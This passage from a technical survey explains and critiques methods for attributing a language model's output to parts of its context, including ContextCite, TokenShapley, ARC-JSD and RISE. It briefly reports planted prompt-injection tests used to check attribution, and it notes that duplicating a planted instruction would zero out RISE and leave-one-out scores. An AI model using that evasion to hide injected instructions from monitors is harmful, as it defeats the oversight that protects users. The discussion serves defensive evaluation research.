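where $N$ is the set of all units and $S$ is the set already present. Passage A adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Passage B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The sum is 0.8, as it should be, and each passage gets half of the bonus.

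Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the units, which takes about a million runs for 20 passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives each retrieved document a separate Shapley value for each output token, and approximates these values with Kernel SHAP when there are many documents.

Kernel SHAP is a kind of *surrogate model*, a simple formula that imitates the language model under removals. The usual choice is linear:

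$$\hat f(v)=b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the coefficient $w_i$ serves as the score. The best fit to our four probabilities is $0.05+0.5v_A+0.3v_B$, which misses each of them by 0.05. The coefficients equal the Shapley values here, but with three or more units this depends on how much weight the fit gives to each subset. Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the two agree. With ten units, a subset that keeps only one of them counts 70 times as much as a subset that keeps five.

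The result also depends on the scale. With log-probabilities, the leave-one-out scores in the same example are 1.10 and 0.59. Their sum is 1.69, now less than the total change of 2.20. So with the same four probabilities, the passages appear to reinforce each other on the probability scale but partly replace each other on the log-probability scale.

### ContextCite

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) is the standard baseline for perturbation methods. It creates each training example for its linear surrogate by keeping each sentence of the context with probability one half, independently of the others. It then rescores the answer and converts its probability $p$ to the logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The logit is easier for a linear surrogate to fit because it can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

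The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(v^{(j)})-b-w\cdot v^{(j)}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

Here $m$ is the number of removals, $g(v^{(j)})$ is the answer's logit under removal $j$, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which suits the problem because few sentences usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The count was often small, even in long contexts.

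Sparsity also lets ContextCite work with fewer removals than there are sentences, which ordinary regression cannot do reliably. In theory, the number of removals it needs grows in proportion to $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that affect the answer. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

The main evaluation covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), Hotpot QA and CNN DailyMail. Their contexts averaged 166, 42 and 32 sentences, respectively. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scored sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. The other, the linear datamodeling score, removed new random sets of sentences, summed the scores of the remaining sentences, and measured the rank correlation between these sums and the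 actual probabilities.

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat averaged attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out, and using up to 256 removals sometimes improved it further. The result also held in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. ContextCite predicted the effects of removals less accurately when the units were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences, or because words depend on each other more strongly.

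Planted attacks provide more independent evidence than these removal tests because we know which sentence should have caused the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into articles and kept the cases where the model followed them. For Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. For Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimized ones.

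One of the misses may not have been a mistake. The attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article, but ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack. Still, a successful attack is easy to locate, because one sentence accounts for most of the change in the output.

ContextCite's random removals also introduce noise. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) ran the official code on 69 correctly answered questions about six-page documents, once with 64 removals and once with 128. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.46. The two runs typically agreed on one or two of the top three blocks of text, with an average overlap of 0.38 (shared blocks divided by all blocks in either top three). Some fits also triggered convergence warnings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues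 suggest checking whether the surrogate predicts the results of a few held-out removals. They expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information.

### How later methods compare

Later work, including AT2, mostly tries to get similar scores from fewer model passes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) returns to leave-one-out and studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all of its values at once.

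*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* keeps the linear surrogate but selects the removals adaptively. After each run, it updates its estimate of every coefficient and the uncertainty around it, draws a random set of coefficients from that estimate, and keeps the sentences whose coefficients are positive. Promising sentences therefore appear in more of the tests. With 40 calls to Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's mean log-probability by these amounts:

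| Dataset | Adaptive method | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 |
| CNN DailyMail | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 |
| TyDi QA | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 |

This conflicts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that their uniform weighting was better than Kernel SHAP, especially with few removals. The bandit paper suggests that LASSO needs more samples, but raising the budget from 20 to 60 calls hardly changed ContextCite's result on Hotpot QA. Its BERTScore (a measure of text similarity, where lower is better here) went from 0.605 to 0.598, while SHAP's improved from 0.668 to 0.527. Another possible reason is that the two other methods were fitted to the mean log-probability, which the table also reports, while ContextCite was fitted to logits.

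Attention can be competitive in other settings. *Tokengeist* (2026) traced outputs through multi-turn conversations with agents and scored how well each method recovered the links between parts of a conversation. On one benchmark, ContextCite scored higher than attention on two of four models, by 55.3 to 52.3 and 54.0 to 50.0, but it needed 64 passes per call, compared with one for attention.

### TokenShapley

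A sentence can contain several facts, and a user may want to know where one year or name came from. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes a Shapley value for every context token. It avoids the enormous number of model runs this would otherwise require by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor.

The method first stores each context token together with an embedding of the words before it in the sentence. To explain the answer token "1932", it embeds the question and the answer so far, and finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings. These nearest neighbours vote on the next token. The output $f(S)$ is 1 if the entries in $S$ vote for "1932" and 0 otherwise. A fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this kind of predictor. The experiments used only one neighbour, so the closest entry in $S$ determines $f(S)$.

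The scores therefore explain the nearest-neighbour predictor, which may not behave like the language model. Suppose only two entries matter, with "503" closest and "1932" second. The predictor returns "1932" only when "503" is absent, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for "1932" and −0.5 for "503". They sum to 0 because the predictor returns "503" with the full context, even though the language model answered "1932".

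Also, only a context token identical to the answer token can get a positive score, so neither the instruction "Answer with a year" nor a passage that spelled the year out in words could ever get a positive score for "1932".

TokenShapley does well at finding supporting text. On QuoteSum, where human labels link key words in an answer to their source passages, it chose the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples with Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method that matches internal vectors. On a smaller set of 197 examples, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%. Neither comparison included ContextCite. On Natural Questions, TokenShapley and ContextCite with 256 removals had nearly equal F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.417 and 0.412.

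These labels mark text that supports the answer, so they test corroboration. When Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of removing sentences on CNN DailyMail with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite with 64 removals did better than TokenShapley, with a drop of 1.38 against 1.01. TokenShapley also did poorly when Trinh and colleagues tested whether its top-ranked unit was necessary and sufficient.

### Unnatural prompts

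Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be the missing fact about Charlie or the new meaning of "he".

Different kinds of removal also correspond to different questions:

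- Deletion shows what happens if the text was never there, and moves everything after it to an earlier position.
- Masking attention, as AT2 does, shows what happens if the model cannot read certain tokens, while the positions stay the same.
- A placeholder shows what happens if the model sees a meaningless symbol there.
- Replacement shows what happens if the text had a different content.

A further concern is that a model may react to the strangeness of a damaged prompt and not to the loss of information. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such prompts are to Gemma-2b. They altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest in film-review sentences. They counted a result as unnatural if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges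 below cover three attribution methods:

| Change to the tokens | Unnatural, instruction-tuned model | Unnatural, model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" symbol | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replaced with a "mask" symbol | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

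Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognize odd text, so the low figures for the fine-tuned model don't necessarily mean that it handles damaged text well. The figures for the instruction-tuned model are more relevant to chatbots, but they come from altering words in short sentences, not from removing whole passages from a long context.

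The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method seems best. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked methods by how many top-scored tokens had to change before the model's prediction flipped. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed closely across three rewriting models but not across the cruder kinds of removal.

In the tests with rewritten text, erasing one token at a time did somewhat better than random scores on film reviews. It needed changes to about 41% of the tokens, compared with 45% for random scores and about 44% for Kernel SHAP. On news classification, no method consistently beat random scores. A weakness of these tests is that the model that rewrites the text may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut.

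Deletion scores may measure the wrong thing even when the prompt remains natural. Abbas and colleagues also tried them for separating retrieved claims from remembered ones. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 removals showed no visible benefit over leave-one-out. It scored 0.507, about chance level, with an uncertainty interval of 0.413 to 0.605, while leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible value at once, so it doesn't test whether the model would use the value in the passage or the one in its memory.

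## What does conditional information measure, and how is it estimated?

Conditional information measures how much the output depends on which of several possible texts appears in a passage's place, whereas deletion shows how the output changes when the passage is removed. For example, a template for the bridge question might allow two versions of passage 1, one giving the opening year as 1932 and the other as 1958.

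### From entropy to RISE

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an output is:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The result is in bits. If a model answers "1932" and "1958" equally often, the entropy is 1 bit. If it answers "1932" 95% of the time and "1958" the other 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it always answers "1932", the entropy is 0.

*Mutual information* is the average fall in entropy from learning something else:

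$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two years passage 1 states, and the model repeats that year 95% of the time and otherwise gives the other. Before we read the passage, both answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. After we read it, the entropy is 0.29 bits. The passage therefore carries 0.71 bits of information about the answer.

*Conditional mutual information* is the same fall in entropy for a reader who already knows the other units. With $C_i$ for the unit and $C_{-i}$ for the rest of the context, it is

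$$I(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i})=H(Y\mid C_{-i})-H(Y\mid C_i,C_{-i})$$

If passage 2 always states the same year as passage 1, we already know the year from passage 2, so the conditional information of passage 1 given passage 2 is 0.

RISE, the method of Sengupta and colleagues, turns these amounts into shares:

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{I(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;Y\mid C_{-j})+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, about $10^{-12}$, prevents division by zero. The scores are never negative and sum to 1. Like gradient norms, they don't show whether a unit supports the answer or works against it.

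Shares also don't show the absolute amounts. Three units with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 bits get the same scores as three units with 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001 bits, although the model in the second case may be answering almost entirely from memory. Sengupta and colleagues say they report when the denominator is close to zero, but they don't give a threshold.

### An average over what the passage could have said

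Entropy is an average of $-\log p$, so a difference between two entropies is an average of a log ratio. If we average first over the outputs for a fixed prompt and then over prompts, we get an expected KL divergence:

$$I(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid C_i,C_{-i})\,\|\,p(Y\mid C_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

The distribution on the left of the double bar is the model's ordinary output. The one on the right is easy to misread as the output without the unit, but it is a weighted average:

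$$p(y\mid C_{-i})=\sum_c p(c\mid C_{-i})\,p(y\mid c,C_{-i})$$

The sum runs over everything the unit could have been, and weights each version by its probability given the rest of the context. In our template, the average output is an even split between "1932" and "1958". Deleting the passage would do something else, because the model would then fall back on its memory. Suppose that it would answer "1932" 80% of the time. The two comparisons give these divergences, in bits:

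| Passage 1 states | Probability of "1932" | Divergence from the average output | Divergence from the output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 1958 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.94 |
| Mean | | 0.71 | 1.04 |

Only the mean of 0.71 bits is the mutual information. Comparing with the output after deletion gives 0.32 bits more, which is the divergence between the average output and the output after deletion. This holds in general, so deletion never underestimates the information on average, and it overestimates it whenever these two outputs differ.

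If we use deletion in place of the average output, conditional information becomes leave-one-out averaged over all possible answers. Leave-one-out measures how much adding a passage changes the log-probability of a single answer. When passage 1 states 1932, that change is 0.25 bits for "1932" and −2 bits for "1958". Weighting these changes by how often the model gives each answer yields $0.95\times0.25-0.05\times2=0.14$ bits, the divergence in the table.

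The distinction may matter for interpreting RISE's results. In one table in Sengupta and colleagues, RISE and leave-one-out have the same mean and standard deviation on both measures, to every printed digit. This may be because the code for this test used deletion for the second term.

A single fixed prompt has no variation, so the average over versions contains only the actual version, both distributions are the same, and every unit has zero information. To get any other result, someone has to specify a distribution of contexts, and the score depends on it. If the template states 1932 in 99% of cases and 1958 in 1%, passage 1 carries only 0.04 bits instead of 0.71, even though the model and its response to each version haven't changed.

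The choice of target can also change the result greatly. Sengupta and colleagues mainly use the next-token distribution but allow a sampled token as an alternative. Suppose that passage 3 has two equally likely wordings, and that the probability of "1932" is 0.95 with one and 0.93 with the other. The wording carries only about 0.001 bits of information about the sampled token, but it carries one bit about the distribution, because the probability of "1932" identifies which wording the prompt used.

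### Information that only exists jointly

A unit can carry no information alone but a lot in combination with another. Suppose a prompt states the positions of two switches and asks whether a lamp is lit. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the exclusive or of the two positions, $Y=A\oplus B$. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other.

If we know only the position of switch A, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so $I(A;Y)=0$. Once we also know the position of switch B, switch A determines whether the lamp is on, so $I(A;Y\mid B)=1$ bit. The same is true for B. The two conditional scores sum to 2 bits, but the lamp's state contains only 1 bit of information. RISE divides each score by this sum and gives each switch 0.5, which hides the double counting.

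To see what conditional information includes, we can split the information of two units into four parts. $U_A$ and $U_B$ are unique to each unit, $R$ is redundant because both units provide it, and $S$ is synergistic because it only appears when we know both. There are competing ways to define the parts, but they all satisfy

$$I(A;Y)=U_A+R,\qquad I(A;Y\mid B)=U_A+S$$

Conditioning therefore removes redundant information but adds synergistic information. Sengupta and colleagues describe their score as a unit's unique contribution, which is accurate only if $S$ is zero. The total information is $U_A+U_B+R+S$, so the two conditional scores sum to more than the total when synergy exceeds redundancy, and to less when it is smaller.

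A mixed case appears in work on tables of data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, measure importance by how much a variable reduces the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. In their example, the outcome is the product of two independent variables $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third variable $Q$ is an imperfect copy of $Z$. If $Q$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.9, their definitions give the following values:

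| Variable | Alone | Given the other two | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.635 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

The product depends equally on $Z$ and $W$, but $W$ gets more than five times the conditional importance of $Z$, because $Q$ can partly replace $Z$ and nothing can replace $W$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend conditional importance for deciding whether to collect another measurement, and Shapley importance for dividing credit among overlapping measurements. They don't treat any column as the correct one.

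A score can also use conditional information without discarding what units share. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) remove from the other features everything that depends on the feature being scored, then condition on what is left. If passage 2 repeats the year from passage 1, removing the year from passage 2 leaves nothing that predicts the answer, and passage 1 keeps its 0.71 bits. The score is meant to explain relationships in data, not the behaviour of a model, and Janssen and colleagues prove that it has the properties they want only for normally distributed data. Still, their work shows that methods using conditional information can treat repetition differently.

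### Estimating it from samples

A language model gives $p(Y\mid C_i,C_{-i})$ directly for any prompt. The average output is harder to compute because a passage could have contained an enormous number of different things. We can instead write a few versions of each unit and average the model's outputs over them. Ten versions each of five units need at most 50 model passes. The result is exact for those versions, but it depends on which versions we choose.

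Sengupta and colleagues instead describe estimation from a collection of prompts, with each unit represented by a vector. They give the cost as

$$O\big(m\cdot \mathrm{CostCMI}(n,d)\big)$$

for $m$ units, $n$ prompts or generation steps, and vectors of dimension $d$. CostCMI is the cost of estimating one conditional mutual information, which depends on the estimator. They name three kinds.

*Nearest-neighbour* estimators treat each prompt as a point, with coordinates for the unit, the rest of the context and the output. They find the distance from each point to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour, then ignore some of the coordinates and count the points within that distance. The estimate is low if many prompts have similar units and similar remaining context but different outputs.

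*Kernel* estimators can approximate the probability densities in the formula by replacing each data point with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. The width of the bumps affects the estimate.

*Variational* estimators train a neural network to score real combinations of unit and output higher than shuffled ones, and use its scores to calculate a lower bound on the information.

All three need prompts that differ in the unit but share the rest of the context. Hardly any two real prompts will match that exactly, so an estimator has to treat similar contexts as identical. Whether this is reasonable depends on the vectors. Estimates from finite samples can also be negative, although the true quantity cannot, and a negative estimate would cause problems for the division in RISE.

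There is also a limit that no better estimator can remove. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. If the bound is valid with 99% probability for every possible distribution, then with at least 96% probability it is no higher than

$$2\ln N+5$$

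for $N$ of at least 50. The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and a million can certify about 47. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the consequence the other way round: the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information.

The reason is easiest to see for a KL divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$. If we replace a fraction $1/N$ of $q$ with $p$, the divergence of $p$ from the resulting mixture is at most $\ln N$, however large its divergence from $q$ was. But $N$ samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from the added part, in which case they look exactly like samples from $q$. A cautious procedure has to allow for this possibility, so it cannot report much more than $\ln N$.

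The limit also applies to conditional information, since ordinary mutual information is the special case in which the rest of the context is constant. It probably matters little for short answers, because one sampled token from a vocabulary of 152,000 contains at most about 17 bits, and a template with two versions of a passage gives at most 1 bit. It matters more for long answers and high-dimensional vectors. The theorem concerns guarantees made without assumptions about the data, so an estimator may be accurate in practice even if nobody can certify it.

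McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies separately, by training one model to predict the output alone and another to predict it from the input. Each estimate tends to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low, but it outperformed variational lower bounds in their synthetic experiments. With a language model, one of the entropies can be computed from the model's own probabilities. Only the average output distribution has to be approximated, and a poor approximation makes the information estimate too large. In our template, approximating it by deletion gave 1.04 bits instead of 0.71.

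### Two scores for a single prompt

Some methods compare output distributions without collecting other prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, propose ARC-JSD, which removes one sentence at a time and rescores the original answer. At each answer token, it compares the next-token distributions with and without the sentence, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

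$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The sentence's score is the sum over the answer tokens. Li and colleagues prefer this measure to the KL divergence because it is symmetric and cannot exceed 1 bit per token, whereas the KL divergence becomes very large when a token's probability is near zero.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also the mutual information between an output token and a fair coin flip that decides whether the sentence is present. ARC-JSD therefore assumes a very simple distribution of contexts, in which the sentence is there half the time and everything else stays the same. For passage 1, which gives the year as 1932, the deletion probabilities above produce a score of 0.04 bits. This score doesn't measure how the output would change if the passage gave a different year.

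Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on TyDi QA, Hotpot QA and MuSiQue, using Qwen2 and Gemma2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted an attribution as correct if the top-ranked sentence was one the dataset marks as evidence. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, they report accuracy about 10.7% higher on average than with the baselines, which included ContextCite, but don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The evidence labels, like those in the TokenShapley tests, measure corroboration, although Li and colleagues aim to find what caused the response.

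Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD is up to three times faster than ContextCite. MuSiQue contexts average 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs about 94 passes, each with one sentence removed. ContextCite needs 2.7 times as many passes with 256 removals, but only about a third as many with 32. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite takes less compute with 32 removals, but found it less accurate.

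Two of their examples use questions that need several facts. One asks for the home city of the company that owns Tom Thumb supermarkets. The text that places the company in Boise scores 6.73, and the text that links Tom Thumb to the company scores 6.14, so both steps are visible in the scores. The other asks for the birth date of a member of the band Ratata. The sentence with the date scores 18.64, but the sentence that identifies the singer as the band's frontman scores only 0.11. Another sentence also connects him to the band, and the answer being rescored already contains his name. Either could explain the low score.

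The scores don't fit the definition. For the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", the top sentence scores 41.86. If each token contributes at most 1 bit, that score requires at least 42 tokens, but the answer has only 22 characters. The ranking may still be right if the code multiplies every score by the same factor. However, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage when every score is below 0.02 bits, and this threshold only makes sense if the scale is known.

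Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the average over alternatives and let the language model supply it. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\,\Pr(r\mid p_{\mu\to v})}$$

where $p_{\mu\to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at that position, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given all the other prompt tokens. Language models only predict forwards, so the method uses Bayes' rule:

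$$B(v)\propto \Pr(v\mid \text{earlier tokens})\times\Pr(\text{later tokens}\mid\text{earlier tokens},v)$$

Suppose the model gives weight to only three tokens where passage 1 has "1932": 0.6 to "1932", 0.3 to "1958" and 0.1 to "1923". If it answers "1932" with probability 0.95 when the passage has "1932" there and 0.05 otherwise, the denominator is 0.59 and the score is $\ln(0.95/0.59)=0.48$ nats. Averaging the scores over all tokens and responses, weighted by their probabilities, gives the conditional mutual information between the token and the response, with the other tokens fixed. An individual score can be negative, which means the response would be more likely on average with other tokens in that position.

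This solves the problem of a single prompt having no variation, but it also gives a score close to zero to any token the model could have guessed, such as "Harbour" between "Sydney" and "Bridge", even if the model needs that word to identify the bridge. The method also doesn't extend easily to whole passages. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token passage has about $10^{94}$ possible versions, so we would have to go back to sampling.

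Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared it with five other methods on six of the models, using four removal and perturbation tests, and report that it was better than or close to the others in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank the methods reliably.

In a prompt with a question about the Cassini space probe, a token with a negative score was making the response worse. Llama-3.2-1B splits the label "Passage" into two tokens, and the negative score belonged to the second, "age". The model assigned a higher probability to "entence". Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the nonsense word "Passentence", but the response changed from a garbled string of quotation marks and dates to one that began "The answer is 1997."

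### RISE-Lite and the learned selector

Sengupta and colleagues also audit prompts with RISE-Lite, a lighter version of their method. They describe it as a scoring module for context units that works with any model, but they don't give a formula. They also don't say which estimator, vectors or distribution of contexts they used for RISE itself.

One RISE-Lite example shows why the distribution of sampled contexts matters. RISE-Lite gives a system instruction 0.27, three passages 0.21, 0.39 and 0.12, and the question approximately 0, whereas perturbation gives the question 0.92. The paper attributes the question's zero to the rest of the context making the question recoverable. But any unit that stays the same across the sampled contexts has zero conditional information, no matter how much the model relies on it. If the test varied the instructions and passages but not the question, holding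 the question fixed is enough to explain its zero. If the contexts came from different questions with the same system instruction, the instruction should have scored zero instead.

Another variant selects which parts of a long context to keep. It always keeps a window $\mathcal R$ of recent units, scores each older unit by $I(C_i;Y\mid\mathcal R)$, and adds the $K$ highest-scoring units. In the learned version, a small network selects which units to keep and is trained jointly with the language model, with a penalty that favors keeping few units.

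The selector conditions each score only on the recent window, so two older passages that state the same fact can both score highly. Sengupta and colleagues claim that the selector suppresses such overlap, but that would require conditioning on the units it has already chosen. The selector can also miss synergy. If two older passages each give the position of one of the two switches, each passage scores zero on its own, and the selector may drop both.

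## What happens to the scores when the context repeats itself?

In the bridge prompt, passages 1 and 2 (A and B below) both give the opening year, and either one is enough for the model. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the probability of "1932" is 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. When A is the only passage with the year, it raises the probability by 0.8, and leave-one-out, Shapley values, a linear surrogate and the gradient all give it that score. When the search engine also returns B, the methods no longer all give the same scores.

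### One fact, two passages

Leave-one-out gives both passages 0, because removing either one leaves the year in the other. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) study how to pay the owners of documents that a model summarizes. They point out that if we drop both passages because neither seems to matter, we lose their whole value. In practice, a second mention may raise the probability slightly, say from 0.90 to 0.93. Each passage then scores 0.03, which measures the confidence added by the repetition rather than the effect of the fact itself.

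A gradient needs values between absent and present. A simple function that matches all four cases is

$$f(a,b)=0.1+0.8\,\big[1-(1-a)(1-b)\big],$$

where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $0.8(1-b)$, which is 0 when B is fully present. This is saturation again, except that a second passage now causes it. Integrated gradients start from the empty prompt, where the derivative is still 0.8, and give each passage an average of 0.4. A real network is more complicated than this function, so its gradients probably won't be exactly 0, but they can be small for the same reason.

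Shapley values are also 0.4 each, because whichever passage is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. A least-squares linear surrogate gives the same scores when every combination of passages is equally likely, because the average probability is 0.9 with A and 0.5 without it. But the surrogate fits poorly, predicting 0.3 with neither passage, 0.7 with one and an impossible 1.1 with both.

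Repeating a fact increases the total attention it receives. Suppose copy A had half of a head's attention before copy B was added, and B matches the query equally well. The softmax now gives a third to A, a third to B and a third to everything else. The fact's total has risen from one half to two thirds, although the answer is the same.

For conditional information, suppose copies A and B always state the same year, four years are equally likely, and the model always repeats the year it reads. The answer then contains 2 bits. A and B together provide both bits, but each scores 0 bits given the other.

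The table extends this to more copies. It gives the score of each copy, with the total over all copies in parentheses.

| Method | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, plain gradient | 0.80 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Shapley, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.40 (0.80) | 0.27 (0.80) | 0.16 (0.80) |
| Linear surrogate | 0.80 | 0.40 (0.80) | 0.20 (0.60) | 0.05 (0.25) |
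| Attention, one head | 0.50 | 0.33 (0.67) | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.17 (0.83) |
| Conditional information, in bits | 2 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The surrogate's total shrinks because random deletions rarely remove every copy of the year. With five copies, one deletion in 32 removes them all. With eight, one in 256 does, so about 78% of runs with 64 deletions would never give the model a prompt without the year, and the surrogate would have no evidence that the year matters.

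The total Shapley value of repeated passages does not always stay constant. Suppose the question is who was prime minister when the bridge opened, so the answer also needs a passage D that lists prime ministers by year. The probability rises by 0.8 only if D is present along with at least one of A and B, which both give the year the bridge opened. With just A and D, each gets 0.4. With B added, D completes the evidence in four of the six possible orders, so D gets 0.53 while A and B get 0.13 each. Repeating the year in a second passage has reduced the combined credit for it from 0.40 to 0.27.

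### RISE and its claims about copies

Because RISE scores are shares, a copy can also change the scores of unrelated units. Suppose an unrelated third passage carries 0.01 bits. When A is the only source of the year, it gets 99.5% of the credit ($2/2.01$) and the third passage gets 0.5%. If we add B, both A and B drop to 0 and the third passage gets 100%, even though the model still takes the year from A or B.

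Sengupta and colleagues prove in their Corollary 1 that two exact duplicates both receive zero, and they present this as an advantage because the method ignores repeated content. However, the example they use to introduce the method requires one of the duplicates to get credit. Someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, C says to take the second right, and the listener turns left. According to Sengupta and colleagues, the explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing. But conditional information does not depend on who spoke first. If B always repeats A, both get zero, and if C's advice sways the listener even rarely, C gets all the credit for a left turn.

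We could credit whichever passage comes first by conditioning each passage only on the ones before it. A would then get 2 bits and B would get 0, but swapping the two passages would also swap their scores.

Proposition 1 of the same paper conflicts with Corollary 1. It concerns an added unit that is redundant, meaning that it tells us nothing about the output once we know the original units, and it claims that adding such a unit leaves all the original scores unchanged. B meets this definition, yet it reduces A's score from 99.5% to 0. Sengupta and colleagues give no proof of the proposition, and the chain rule for mutual information shows what goes wrong. If B adds nothing to A and D, then

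$$I(A;Y\mid B,D)=I(A;Y\mid D)-I(B;Y\mid D).$$

Adding B reduces A's conditional information by exactly the information B would provide without A, which is all 2 bits if B is a copy of A. It stays the same only if B would provide no information even without A, as with a passage on an irrelevant topic. The proposition therefore holds for padding but fails for copies, the case RISE is meant to handle.

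Sengupta and colleagues also warn that if a prompt repeats a safety instruction five times, ordinary methods may score it as about five times as important. They argue that a trustworthy explanation should give the instruction the same importance however often it appears. Of the methods in the table, only attention comes close to the fivefold increase, and only when the instruction starts with a small share. If one copy has 2% of a head's attention, five copies have 9.3% in total. RISE never increases the instruction's importance, but its score still changes, falling to zero with the second copy.

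This could be a serious problem for monitoring for planted instructions, one of the uses they propose. An attacker who plants the same instruction twice, so that the two copies always occur together, would reduce each copy's ideal RISE score to zero. Leave-one-out has the same weakness.

The RISE selector makes the opposite error because it doesn't account for overlap among the older units it chooses from. If it can keep two units, and the candidates are copies A and B with 2 bits each and a different passage with 1 bit, it keeps both copies and drops the other passage.

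Their appendix handles duplication better by scoring a whole group of units given everything outside it. The group containing A and B scores 2 bits. The appendix also includes a proof that the group's score equals the score of a single member whenever the other members are redundant. This is false for exact copies, since the group scores 2 bits and each copy scores 0. The group score itself is sound, but using it requires first deciding which units belong together.

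### How common are copies?

*One Fact, Many Places* measures repetition in two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables. Its annotator, the AI model Claude, searched for every location that establishes a required fact by itself. A location counted as a strict copy only if it stated the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" was not a strict copy of 33%.

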